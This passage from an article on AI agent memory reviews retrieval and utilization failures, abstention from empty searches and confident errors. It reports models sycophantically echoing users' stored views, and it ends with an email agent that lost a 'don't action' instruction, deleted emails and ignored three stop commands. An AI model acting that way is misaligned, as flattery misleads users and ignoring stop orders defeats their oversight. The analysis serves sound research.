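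People show a similar pattern, called *retrieval-induced forgetting*, which psychologists first demonstrated in 1994. Participants study pairs such as "metal–iron", "metal–silver" and "tree–birch", then practise recalling the second word of some pairs, such as "iron". In 2011, Leilani Goodmon and Michael Anderson reported that people later recalled 81% of the practised words, 68% of the words from categories they hadn't practised, and only 55% of the unpractised words from practised categories, such as "silver".

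Recalling one memory can make a related one harder to recall. Psychologists disagree about whether the mind actively suppresses the related memory or the recalled one blocks it by coming to mind more easily. In an agent's memory, normally only the second explanation applies. Retrieving one record leaves the text and embeddings of the others unchanged, so a developer can undo the effect by changing the retrieval scores.

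### Memories that do not belong

Recall can also favour a user's stored details when they are irrelevant to the question. *PersistBench* tested 18 language models on this, with an average of ten memories in each prompt. In 200 cases, a memory from one part of the user's life could spoil an answer about another. Another 200 tested *sycophancy*, where the model agrees with the user's recorded views when it should answer objectively. A further 100 checked whether the model used helpful memories.

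| Model | Irrelevant memory affected the answer | Sycophancy | Failed to make full use of a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |

These rates are far higher than a typical user would see. The researchers searched for cases that made models fail, and on the first two measures they counted a model as failing if any of three answers was bad. The models are also at least about a year old. But memory was clearly part of the cause, since replacing the memories with those from other cases cut the rate of irrelevant influence to between a half and a twelfth of its original level. Sycophancy also fell substantially when the models had no memories.

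The main tests put every memory in the prompt, so these errors arose when the model read the memories. A search could prevent some of these errors by leaving memories out. The strict similarity threshold that stopped irrelevant memories from spoiling answers also cut sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but it made the models fail nearly every case in which a memory should have helped.

Having a language model choose the memories was a milder compromise. It reduced irrelevant influence from 50% to 31% and raised failures to use helpful memories from 19% to 27%. Sycophancy hardly changed, probably because a user's opinion about an investment, for example, is relevant to a question about that investment. The filter keeps the opinion, and the reader model still has to avoid treating it as evidence. The prompt with the best balance in these tests included an instruction never to treat the user's beliefs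 as fact.

### When recent or frequent records should win

Favouring recent records is right when a fact has one current value and the dates are reliable, as with an address, a job or a sports team. It works best for choosing between versions of the same fact. When Murshed added a recency bonus to every record's score, the current version came first for 78.4% of questions. Sorting only the two most similar records by date raised this to 92.5%. In the sauce example, the allergy record is one of the two most similar, so this method would have kept it in the results.

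The difficulty is recognizing when two records are versions of the same fact. One of Murshed's systems overwrote a record if a new one was similar enough. It put the current version first for 85.9% of questions when every record used full names, but for only 51.3% when later records used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". Dates can also be misleading, because the system may treat an old email's contents as new if a user imports it today. And some new facts don't replace old ones. For example, a person who develops a second allergy still has the first.

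Frequent use is a good sign of a memory's value when an agent repeats similar tasks. Xiong and colleagues took the stores built with the strict check and deleted cases that their agents had rarely retrieved. The health-records agent's store shrank from 1,012 cases to 302, and the agent's accuracy stayed at about 39%. The same rule would be dangerous for a memory like Maya's allergy, which a user may need only a few times a year.

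## How often retrieval is the cause of an error

If an assistant suggests pad thai for Maya, the system may have lost the record of her allergy or ranked it too low, or the reader model may have received the record but not used it. The suggestion alone doesn't show which of these happened. Better search would help only if the record was ranked too low, so it matters how often each failure occurs. Researchers' estimates differ widely, partly because they classify the same failures differently.

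### Four checks on one wrong answer

*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) describes a user with a pollen allergy who asks an assistant to polish an email. In the email, the user mentions sneezing often and suggests meeting at a tea house instead of the park. Suppose the user later asks for a spring picnic spot and the assistant recommends a meadow in full bloom.

To find the cause, a developer can first repeat the request with the memory switched off. If the assistant recommends the same meadow, its memory probably made no difference.

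The developer then asks, "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" and looks at the records that the picnic request retrieved. Finally, the developer repeats the picnic request with the line "This user has a pollen allergy" in the context.

| Direct question | Allergy among the retrieved records | Answer with the fact in context | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | No | Safe | Writing |
| Right | No | Safe | Retrieval |
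| Right | Yes | Safe | Use: vague wording or other text hid the fact |
| Right | Yes | Meadow again | Use: the model did not connect pollen with the picnic |

A wrong reply to the direct question could also mean that the search failed twice, so the developer has to read the store before concluding that the system never recorded the allergy. If the search missed the allergy, but the model would have recommended the meadow even with that fact, the answer has two faults and better retrieval alone won't fix it.

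Feng and colleagues ran checks like these on 1,000 user preferences and 16 systems. Without conversation history, the models answered fewer than 3% of the direct questions correctly, so correct answers depended on memory. For Mem0, the researchers examined 722 cases in which the system could state a preference but did not act on it. They gave the reader model (GPT-4o-mini) the original piece of conversation in one run and the bare fact in another.

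A case counted as a retrieval failure if supplying the conversation was enough to correct the answer (30.7%), a comprehension failure if only supplying the bare fact corrected it (53.0%), and an application failure if neither did (16.2%). Retrieval failures were most common when the user had stated the preference outright, at 48.7% of cases, and made up only 11.3% when it had come up in passing, as in the email.

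These shares probably understate how often retrieval caused the error. They are based on how the answers changed, not on a check of the records that Mem0 retrieved. Mem0 stores short facts, and it could answer the direct question in all 722 cases, so its store presumably contained something close to the bare fact. If the search missed that record and the bare fact would have fixed the answer, retrieval caused the error, even if the model couldn't work out the preference from the original conversation.

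### Three ways of writing and three ways of searching

In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) varied the storage format and the search method separately. They stored the LoCoMo conversations as raw chunks of three turns, as extracted facts, or as one summary per session. They searched each store with embeddings, with keywords, or with both followed by a reranker (GPT-5.2). Every search returned five records, and GPT-5-mini answered the same 1,540 questions each time. The table gives percentages of all questions.

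| Stored text | Search | Correct | Retrieval failure | Utilization failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks | Embeddings | 77.9 | 15.8 | 5.4 |
| Raw chunks | Keywords | 59.2 | 35.3 | 5.1 |
| Raw chunks | Both, reranked | 81.1 | 11.4 | 6.2 |
| Extracted facts | Embeddings | 72.2 | 21.2 | 5.9 |
| Extracted facts | Keywords | 49.4 | 46.3 | 3.9 |
| Extracted facts | Both, reranked | 77.3 | 15.1 | 6.9 |
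| Summaries | Embeddings | 70.1 | 20.4 | 8.1 |
| Summaries | Keywords | 62.7 | 29.8 | 6.4 |
| Summaries | Both, reranked | 73.3 | 18.2 | 7.1 |

The few remaining answers contradicted the records that the search had returned. Average accuracy ranged from 57.1% with keyword search to 77.2% with the reranked search. Yuan and colleagues report that accuracy varied by only 3 to 8 points across methods of writing memories, and they conclude that developers have more to gain from better retrieval than from more elaborate writing methods.

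Their results support that claim less clearly than the averages suggest. With keyword search, how memories were written changed accuracy by 13 points. The 20-point range across search methods depends on including keyword-only search. Accuracy differed by only 3 to 5 points between embedding search and reranked search, while how memories were written changed it by about 8 points under both. A developer who stored summaries and searched them with embeddings would have gained 7.8 points by storing raw chunks instead, and 3.2 points by adding keyword search and the reranker.

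How often retrieval is the cause also depends on how retrieval failure is defined. Yuan and colleagues include cases where the stored records lacked the necessary detail, which Garg and colleagues would count as summarization failures. For example, if a summary records only that Maya has "dietary needs", no search of it can recover the detail about peanuts.

When a system stores raw chunks, it keeps the conversation word for word, so a retrieval failure means that the search missed the information. These failures made up 61% of all errors with the reranked search, 71% with embeddings and 87% with keywords, so search was the main cause of error. With extracted facts and summaries, the same reranked search produced 4 to 7 percentage points more retrieval failures than with raw chunks. Some of these records were probably harder to find, and others no longer contained the answer. Yuan and colleagues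 did not measure the two causes separately, so their figures for facts and summaries show how often the retrieved memories lacked the needed information, but not how often a better search would have helped.

### Wrong answers with the evidence in the context

Other tests found much larger losses after retrieval. *Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 400 incomplete requests, such as one to book "that flight". The agents had to use earlier conversations to fill in the missing details of a tool call. The details were scored with F1, which here combines how many of the needed values the agent supplied and how many of its values were right. The score was 10.0 out of 100 without retrieval, 30.7 with the best search and 53.8 with exactly the right memories in the context.

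Shen and colleagues conclude from the 23-point gap between the last two figures that retrieval is the main bottleneck. But even with perfect retrieval, the agent fell 46 points short of a full score. Some of that shortfall was not a failure to use memory, since the largest errors concerned values that nobody had mentioned, which the agent should have taken from the tool's default settings. The reader models also came from the Qwen2.5 family, released in 2024. When the researchers sorted the errors by type, missed records were still the largest group, even for the strongest systems.

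*UTILMEM* (Qing, Shi and Vosoughi, 2026) tested longer answers, such as plans that draw on several past sessions. Two judge models scored each answer out of 10 against a reference written from only the relevant sessions, and a score of 6 or less counted as a clear loss. Even when the search had found at least 80% of the relevant sessions, 53% of answers about mental wellness and 29% of those analysing documents scored 6 or less. The sessions the search missed may have made some of these answers worse.

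In a separate test, Qing and colleagues supplied every relevant session and added irrelevant ones. Adding 40 similar-looking sessions lowered scores from 100 to between 47.4 and 57.2, depending on the model. The starting score came from a light paraphrase of the reference, so the drop includes ordinary differences between two separately written answers. Comparing similar sessions with unrelated ones avoids this problem. Adding ten similar sessions lowered the score by 8 to 19 points more than adding ten unrelated ones.

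Utilization failures were less common in *AMemGym* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026), which simulates users whose circumstances change. The agent answers multiple-choice questions that depend on two or three current facts about the user. When the researchers supplied those facts, every model scored above 0.8 out of 1.

Cheng and colleagues sorted the errors by asking the agent for each fact directly. If the agent gave every fact correctly but had still chosen the wrong answer, they counted a utilization failure. Otherwise, they checked whether it could give the missing fact around the time the user revealed it. They counted a reading failure if it could and a writing failure if it could not. For an agent that kept rewritten notes in its context, the rates were 29.3% for writing, 24.2% for reading and 11.8% for utilization. This agent did not search its notes, so a reading failure here means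 it lost or overlooked something in them.

For agents that do search, this method can misclassify a retrieval failure as a utilization failure, because an agent may find a fact only when asked for it directly, as A-Mem usually did on InMind.

*MemAudit* provides evidence about failures in reading stored records as well as in searching for them. Its agents helped 50 simulated users, and a model then tried to reconstruct 31 hidden facts about each user from what the agent had stored. For three of the systems, the average score was 0.61 to 0.62 out of 1 when the model had the full store and 0.47 to 0.54 when it had only the top five records. One of these systems stored every turn word for word. From its full store, the model recovered 67% of the facts that users had apparently disclosed, compared with 51% from five records.

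A failure to store information can't explain the missing third, because that system kept everything. The model may have overlooked or misread the evidence, the judge may have graded the answer too strictly, or the user may never have mentioned the fact. Human reviewers checked 30 of the failures blamed on memory and could confirm in only 22 that the user had disclosed the fact.

### Tests aimed at one stage

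Garg and colleagues wrote short tests that each stress a particular stage. The table shows where most failures occurred.

| What the agent has to remember | Main failure |
|---|---|
| A rule whose parts are spread across a text | Summarization |
| Small details from a long description of a person | Summarization (storage for Mem0) |
| Two to five preferences from separate conversations | Retrieval |
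| A chain of two to four facts from separate conversations | Retrieval |

In one example, a character called Thorne builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The memory recorded the hobby and loosely linked it to motivation, but omitted the threshold, so the reader model couldn't infer that a motivation of 5 was too low.

Garg and colleagues also tested a store that kept each conversation word for word. It did best on the rules, where summaries tend to drop conditions, and worst on chains and scattered preferences, where the search has to find several records. StructMem, which uses a graph, did well on chains but badly on scattered preferences, and Mem0 did the opposite. A developer who tested only one kind of question could therefore misjudge which stage to improve.

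Utilization failures were rare in these tests except when a question named a person the agent had no information about. In those cases, retrieving more records brought in descriptions of other people. The reader model sometimes wrote that it didn't remember the person and then based its answer on someone else's habits.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Most LoCoMo questions ask for something a speaker said, so the reader model has little to do once it has the right record. For a tool call or a long plan, the model also has to decide which details apply and combine them. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests sycophancy in agents with memory, 61% to 62% of the errors made by Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem occurred after the search had returned the relevant memory.

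Even on the same task, how often retrieval causes the error depends on the memory system. On the *MemSyco-Bench* questions where a memory conflicts with other evidence, A-Mem mostly failed after retrieving the memory (74.1%), while LightMem mostly failed to retrieve it (95.7%).

Reader models differ just as much. Feng and colleagues gave some models the whole conversation history, so retrieval could not fail. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3% of the preferences it could state when asked, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on about two-thirds. When Mem0's shorter records replaced the full history, GPT-4o-mini's rate rose to 54.6%. Retrieval can therefore help a weak reader model by leaving text out, as well as by finding the right record.

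The number of records returned also affects whether an error counts as a retrieval failure or a utilization failure. A search that returns one record will often miss the right one. A system that puts its entire store in the context can't have a retrieval failure, so any error about a stored fact counts as a utilization failure. For searches that return several records, the label depends on the definition. Yuan and colleagues count a utilization failure if at least one relevant record arrived and the answer was still wrong, even if the search also returned four misleading records. Qing and colleagues treat misleading records as a problem of retrieval precision.

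Early failures can also hide later ones. When Cheng and colleagues let an agent improve its note-taking from feedback, its writing failures fell from 29.3% to 26.3%, but its utilization failures rose from 11.8% to 13.6%. The agent probably remembered some facts it would previously have missed, then failed to use them. Shen and colleagues also found that unused evidence made up a larger share of errors in stronger systems. A low rate of utilization failures in a system with poor recall is therefore weak evidence that better search would solve most of its problems.

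When an agent wrongly answers a simple question about a stated fact, the search is the first thing to check. When a task requires the agent to act on a fact or combine several facts, many errors would probably remain even if the search were perfect.

### How reliable the measurements are

Most of these studies use a language model to decide where an answer went wrong. Garg and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 98.4% of 364 classifications. But the sample contained no utilization failures, so this result doesn't show whether the judge would recognize one. The stored texts were also short, which made classification easier.

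Longer histories are much harder to diagnose. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recorded every operation of four memory systems. After excluding cases where the answer key or the judge was wrong, they had people find the earliest decisive mistake in 160 failures. The best automatic method identified the type of error in 54.4% of cases. With seven types to choose from, that is well above chance, but too unreliable to support conclusions that rest on a difference of a few points. Using the diagnoses to revise prompts still raised accuracy by up to 7.62 points.

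Answer keys also need checking. In one of Garg and colleagues' examples, Marek gives a carved coin only to people who have been his friends for at least seven years. Asked whether a friend of eight years will get one, the reader model answered, "Probably — but not guaranteed." The researchers counted this as a reasoning failure because the expected answer was yes. But the rule doesn't guarantee a coin to everyone who has been a friend that long, so the model's answer was arguably better than the expected one.

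The conversations are mostly synthetic, and their design can favour either side. Feng and colleagues put each preference in a single passage with few competing passages, which makes retrieval easier than it would be in years of real chats. Qing and colleagues kept only questions whose answers got worse when they removed sessions, which penalizes systems that compress their records. Recorded conversations can also distort a comparison. Cheng and colleagues found that the memory set-up that ranked first in live conversations ranked fourth when it had to learn from another model's conversations.

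Average scores can hide the failures that matter most. In *MemAudit*, agents completed about 99.9% of their tasks even without memory, so task completion was a poor measure of what they remembered. With five retrieved records, the reconstruction score was 0.72 to 0.74 for preferences about how the assistant should help, but only 0.23 to 0.35 for one-off events in the user's life. Feng and colleagues found that agents were least likely to act on health and medical preferences. If one request in 500 depends on an allergy, an assistant that misses the allergy every time can still score 99.8%, so a developer needs to test and report those requests separately.

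## What an agent believes when it finds nothing or only part

When a search misses the record of Maya's peanut allergy, the agent still has to answer. It may reply that it knows of no allergies, or plan a meal as if she had none. Here, an agent *believes* whatever it asserts or relies on, whether or not the model has an inner opinion. An assistant that suggests pad thai for Maya believes that she can eat peanuts, even if it never mentions them. Such a belief can be false even when every record in the store is true.

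### What an empty result can mean

Suppose a user asks, "Have I ever told you what Maya can't eat?" and the search result is empty, meaning that none of the returned records is relevant. The user may never have mentioned it, the system may have failed to record it or since deleted it, or the search may have missed a record that is in the store. *MemAudit* separates these cases by checking what its simulated users disclosed and what the full store contains. An agent mid-conversation usually can't make these checks, so all three cases look the same to it.

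An agent may also find nothing because the search failed to run. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying what business agents may do, gives the example of an agent that assumes a facility has zero capacity because the database timed out. The method labels every lookup as resolved, empty, failed or stale. An empty lookup counts as a "no" only if the developer has decided that the source covers the question well enough.

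### How much an empty search should count

Let h be the chance, before the search, that the store holds a relevant record. Let r be the hit rate, the chance that the search finds such a record if it exists, and assume that the search never returns a false match. An empty result can then come about in two ways. Either the record exists and the search missed it, which has probability h(1 − r), or there is no record, which has probability 1 − h. The chance that the record exists after an empty search is the first probability divided by the sum of both:

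P(record exists, given an empty search) = h(1 − r) / (h(1 − r) + 1 − h)

| Chance before the search (h) | After an empty search, r = 0.95 | After an empty search, r = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.89 |

If the odds start even, an empty result from the good search nearly settles the question, while one from the poor search barely changes the odds. The 0.12 figure is the best target recall that Li and colleagues measured on InMind's indirect questions, such as the macaron request. A-Mem, the system that achieved it, also answered every direct question correctly, so r depends on the question as well as the system.

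Equivalently, an empty search multiplies the odds that a record exists by 1 − r. If misses were independent, about 23 empty searches with a hit rate of 0.12 would lower the odds as much as one with a hit rate of 0.95. But misses are seldom independent, because the same cue returns the same records, and every rewording of the macaron request may fail to mention nuts.

The formula concerns records, but the user asked about something they might have said, so r has to be multiplied by the chance that the system recorded the statement. The systems that Zhan and colleagues tested failed to store 38.5% of users' own claims, which would make that chance 0.615. Even with r = 0.95 and a starting probability of 50%, there would still be a 29% chance that the user had said it. "I found no record of that" is therefore a much safer reply than "You never told me."

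### When a model may answer "no"

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, tested whether language models can tell when a missing item justifies a "no". In one example, the model is asked whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title, and is given a list of titles that don't contain the phrase. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. If it is the top 20 results of a keyword search, or a complete index of the main track only, the answer is unknown. A top-k memory search returns a list like the keyword results. A field that holds all of Maya's known allergies would be more like the official index, as long as the system keeps it complete.

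Their benchmark has 2,500 pairs of examples. The examples in each pair have the same question and facts, and differ only in how they describe what the evidence covers. The table shows two error rates for each model and prompt: how often the model answered "no" when the evidence was incomplete, and how often it answered "unknown" when the evidence was complete.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
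|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 37.2% / 21.6% | 40.8% / 11.8% | 76.0% / 0.9% |
| Rule explained | 26.9% / 13.2% | 13.3% / 19.6% | 44.6% / 5.4% |
| Rule explained, "unknown" as the default | 13.0% / 30.6% | 12.1% / 21.7% | 31.0% / 6.8% |

Making "unknown" the default helped Gemma overall. For Qwen, it halved one error and more than doubled the other.

The models did worst when they had to infer from the type of source that a list was partial. In the main prompting conditions, they recognized this at most 27.9% of the time. Agents often have to make the same inference, because search results may come without a note about what the search left out. When the text described the list's coverage explicitly, and the prompt explained the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models got both the complete and the partial version right in 95% to 100% of pairs. Adding a line such as "these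 are the five closest matches among 3,000 records" might therefore help a lot, although the study tested only three fairly small models and did not try this on an agent's memory.

*GroundEval* (2026) tests how an agent arrives at the answer "no". In one question, the agent must say whether anyone wrote a postmortem for a customer escalation. The correct answer is no, but the agent also has to check the places where a postmortem would be, and one empty search is not enough. This requirement is reasonable because an agent that was right only by luck would be wrong the next time a postmortem existed.

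### A postcard from the wrong place

Partial recall causes a different problem, because the agent has some information to use. In a test case from Garg and colleagues, a character called Amara sends her old teacher postcards, but "only when she is physically in her hometown". The question is whether she would write one while on holiday at a coastal resort far from where she grew up, and the correct answer is no.

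The search returned two records, one that Amara writes to the teacher "only during certain visits to places" and one that she keeps a stack of postcards from places she loves. The reader model answered, "Maybe — she does sometimes, but not every trip." Garg and colleagues class this as a retrieval failure because the store held enough information to recover the hometown condition. With that condition, the answer was a clear no. "Maybe" was sensible given only the two records, so the error occurred in retrieval, before the model started to reason.

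The phrase "certain visits" was vague, but it showed that there was a condition, so an agent could have searched again to find out which visits count. If the record had included only the fact that Amara writes to her teacher when she travels, the model would probably have answered yes and had no reason to look further.

A missing exception is harder to notice than a missing answer. If someone asks for Amara's address and the search doesn't find it, the reply has an obvious gap. But if the agent retrieves "Amara writes to her teacher when she travels" without the exception, the sentence still reads as a complete answer, and the agent has no reason to look for an exception unless it suspects that one exists. Similarly, "Maya loves Thai noodles" seems to be all that a cook needs to know.

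Partial recall can also lead to a firm wrong answer. Another character, Eldon, performs a private victory jig whenever the guildmaster gives him a thumbs-up. When the model was asked whether he would do the jig now, after a thumbs-up, the search returned one record about the guildmaster's gesture and one about Eldon's modesty, but none about the jig. The model answered "Unlikely" and cited Eldon's modesty, using a true record about something else in place of the missing one.

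### Partial evidence makes models less cautious

*CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) found that models answering medical questions were less careful with incomplete evidence than with none. A typical question asks which disease the drug lovastatin treats. The expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia, but the page supplied to the model mentions only hyperlipidemia, the broader family. The model can choose among five diseases or "Not enough information to tell".

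To test the effect of a partial match while keeping the question fixed, researchers took 130 pages that named the exact disease and either replaced the name with that of the disease's family or deleted the sentence. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters declined to answer less often when the page named the family than when the sentence was deleted, by an average of 17.4 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 43.8% with the family name and 70.0% with the sentence deleted. In a separate comparison across different questions, Qwen declined 55.3% of the time when the page named the family and 83.8% when it mentioned neither the disease nor its family. That gap is not good evidence of the page's effect, because the two groups contain different questions and Qwen showed nearly the same gap with no page.

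The models' confidence was a poor indicator of whether their answers were right. On pages that named only the disease family, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 59% to 72% of the time, where 50% would be chance. For the drug moxifloxacin, the page mentioned pneumonia and the expected answer was one particular type. All five models tested picked some bacterial pneumonia, with confidence as high as 1.00. Telling the models to decline when a page names only a broad category made them decline more often on every kind of page. On pages that did name the disease, the share of correct answers fell by 6.3 percentage points.

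The multiple-choice format probably makes this look worse than it would be in conversation, because it doesn't let a model answer "hyperlipidemia". When Rayeed and colleagues removed the options, no model named the exact disease from a family-only page, but 17.5% to 45.0% of the answers gave the family, which is correct but incomplete. An assistant that has only the record "Tom's daughter has a food allergy" can likewise report the allergy and say it doesn't know which food. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) points out that most tests can't reward such a reply because they score one answer per question, while a partly covered question requires a model to answer some parts and abstain on others.

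### Accurate systems can be wrong without warning

*Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) compared how memory systems fail over a longer period. A program wrote the life events of six fictional users, and a language model turned them into nine weeks of chats and emails. Each system answered questions at weeks 3, 6 and 9, giving 972 answers in total. The most accurate system combined a graph, a log of events and a short written summary, while a plain embedding search was the least accurate.

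| | Most accurate system | Least accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.4% | 72.9% |
| Errors that gave a specific wrong answer | 124 | 165 |
| Errors that were abstentions | 8 | 98 |
| Share of errors that were specific | 93.9% | 62.7% |

When the weaker system failed, it reported not knowing the answer more than a third of the time. The better system hardly ever did this when it failed, so its users got almost no warning of its errors.

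The better system still gave specific wrong answers less often overall, to 12.8% of all questions compared with 17.0% for the weaker one. Such answers made up a large share of its errors partly because it so rarely abstained by mistake. When Spencer had a second, stricter judge model regrade everything, the contrast in how the systems failed remained (85.4% against 62.5%), but specific wrong answers now made up about 23% to 24% of all answers for each of the four memory systems. The better system's advantage on that measure therefore depends on the judge. All the answers came from one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so another reader model might abstain more.

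Some confident errors begin when a system writes a record, and the system can abstain then too. Owolabi, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *When to Remember, When to Abstain*, studied a pipeline at Meta that builds a memory from a user's existing content. They ran it on 100 synthetic users and checked 4,715 statements that it proposed to store. The source supported 96.2% of statements of most kinds, but only 77.9% of those about values and beliefs. A system could make such an error by inferring a principle about nature from frequent posts about hiking, which may show only that the user enjoys hiking.

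They compared a confidence threshold for every statement with one for values only. Both kept about 80% of the statements.

| What the system stored | Supported by the source | Important facts covered (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 92.2% | 85.3% |
| Statements above a general threshold | 93.8% | 70.3% |
| All statements except low-confidence ones about values | 96.0% | 83.3% |

Careless abstention loses facts. The general threshold reduced coverage by about 15 points, and later searches can't find any of the facts it removed. The exact figures depend on which model is the judge. On the same subset of statements about values, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 84.0% as supported and GPT-5 only 62.4%. Both gave statements about values a much lower support rate than all other statements, so treating them separately seems justified.

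### Feeling of knowing

The *feeling of knowing* is a person's sense, before recalling something, of whether they know it. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) summarizes an influential account by Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens, in which a quick first judgment determines whether a person starts to search their memory. If nothing comes up, whether they continue depends on how strong the feeling still is and how much effort further searching would take. If a candidate answer comes up, whether they give it depends on a separate judgment of confidence.

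*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes experiments in which people searched longer before giving up on words they were more likely to recall. They behaved as if they had an estimate of h in the formula for an empty search, and a high h is a good reason not to accept the first empty result.

Language models have something similar for knowledge in their weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) describes facts that a model can recognize among several options but can't produce when asked, though extra reasoning sometimes recovers them. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that after a model is updated, a method built to estimate what it knew before may still reflect the old version. An external store changes with every conversation while the weights stay the same, so a model has no basis for judging what the store contains unless the system gives it some information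 about the contents.

### What a summary of the store can reveal

Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Knowing the Store*, tested what that information could be. They gave models a summary that omits the stored values but lists how many records are active, replaced, cancelled or expired, along with the names of attributes such as "hiking_preference" and "exam_date". Before any search, the model judges, for example, whether the store covers the question, which Mullick and Tüzün equate with the feeling of knowing, or whether it contains something the agent must no longer use, such as a plan the user has called off.

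Most of their tests concern the second judgment. In one example, a user asks what to expect on their next trip to Carnival in Brazil. In one version of the memory store the trip is planned, in another the user has cancelled it, and in a third there is no trip. The researchers wrote 148 such questions, each paired with three versions of the store, so an agent can't work out the answer from the wording of the question alone.

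They compared the models with a *name lookup*, which needs no language model. It computes the cosine similarity between the question and each listed name and takes the highest value. Each score below is the probability that a case with outdated or cancelled content gets a higher rating than a case without it, so guessing would score 0.50.

| Reader | Summary names replaced attributes only | Summary also names cancelled and expired ones |
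|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.85 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The stronger models lead in the first column because they also use the counts. Cancelling the Carnival trip changes the number of cancelled records from 0 to 1 but adds no name to the list, so the lookup can't detect it. For replaced facts, which the summary names, no model reliably beat the lookup when the list was short. Adding the missing names raised the lookup's score to 0.88, higher than the strongest models scored without them. The information recorded in the store seems to matter more here than the choice of model.

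When the researchers padded the list to 60 names, the lookup's score on replaced facts fell from 0.92 to 0.74, and two GPT-5.6 models beat it by 0.13 to 0.14. Claude Opus 5's score fell along with the lookup's, so a strong model does not always avoid the drop. GPT-4.1 mini was not clearly better than a lookup that used every name at judging whether the store covered a question.

Rewriting the questions to share no content word with the names lowered the lookup's score by only 0.02, but the rewritten questions were still about the same subjects. A lookup would probably not connect a question about macarons with an attribute called "food_allergies", while a model that read the name might. This is a reason to show the model the list of names even where the lookup scores equally well.

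Existing systems don't provide such good summaries. With only what one memory system, FR-Bank, writes about its own records, the lookup's score fell from 0.75 to 0.59 and GPT-4.1 mini's from 0.73 to 0.60. All the users were synthetic, and Mullick and Tüzün did not test whether better judgments lead to better answers. They may not always, since *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that models can recognize that a question lacks necessary information and still give a definite answer.

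### Answering in three states

A system can instead tie the agent's confidence to what the search returns. Stern and Nadel (2026), in *Drawing on Memory*, built an agent that stores each fact with a *scene*, a short, vivid description that includes the same details. For a user who finished a charity run in 35 minutes, the scene is a corkboard with a race bib that reads "Finished: 35:00". When a question arrives, the agent follows one of three rules:

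| What the search finds | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| The fact and its scene | Reconstructs the scene and answers with high confidence |
| The fact only | Answers with medium confidence and invents no scene |
| Nothing | States that it doesn't have the information stored |

On 99 LongMemEval questions, the agent with scenes scored 73.7%, and a version that stored only facts scored 53.5%. The gain came from questions that involve time, changes or several sessions. On questions the agent should decline, the scores were 100% and 95%, a difference of one question. Both versions could use the last two rules, so the experiment measures the value of scenes, and the effect of three-state answering remains unknown.

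The rules also have two weaknesses. The agent makes up the corkboard, and Stern and Nadel label every scene "not evidence". Finding a scene shows that the system once wrote one, which is a weak reason to be more confident in the fact. The user's original words would be a better basis for high confidence. The last rule also treats every empty search alike, although a missed record is likely for some questions and unlikely for others.

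### The cost of abstaining too often

An agent can avoid every false claim about its memory by never claiming to remember anything. Stern and Nadel also tested an agent with no instructions for storing memories. It correctly declined all 20 questions that it should have declined, but got the other 80 wrong.

A prompt can lead a model to abstain even when it has the answer. In an early trial by Poikarayil and colleagues, the prompt encouraged the model to reply "UNKNOWN" when unsure. The current fact was in the context with three unrelated statements, but the model still replied "UNKNOWN" to 34 of 74 questions. With the final prompt, both models they tested answered all 74 correctly. The trial was exploratory, but it shows how much an abstention rate can depend on a line of instructions.

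How often an agent should abstain depends on what an error costs. Suppose a right answer is worth G, a wrong one costs L, and abstaining is worth nothing. Answering is worthwhile if the chance p of being right satisfies

p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (G + L)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the agent should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm, the agent needs to be more than 99% sure. Suppose a record is as likely to exist as not, and a search finds existing records 95% of the time. After one empty search, there is still about a 5% chance that the record exists. That chance is low enough for the agent to tell a user that they have no favourite film on record, but too high for it to serve Maya peanuts because it found no record of an allergy.

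## What an agent does when a memory is missing or wrong

If an assistant has no record of Maya's allergy and suggests pad thai, someone can still read the suggestion and object. But many agents also act on their own, by sending emails, deleting files or spending money. If one of these agents has no memory of the instruction "ask before deleting", it may delete files without permission. It has little reason to notice that the instruction is missing, because it still has the task and every tool needed to finish it.

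### An inbox in February 2026

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, described such a case in a post that Simon Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog. Yue had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

According to Fortune (2026), the arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger *compaction*, in which the system replaces an agent's long working history with a summary so that the agent can keep working. She said the agent lost her instruction during compaction and began running commands to trash old emails. She told it to stop three times in three minutes, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer.

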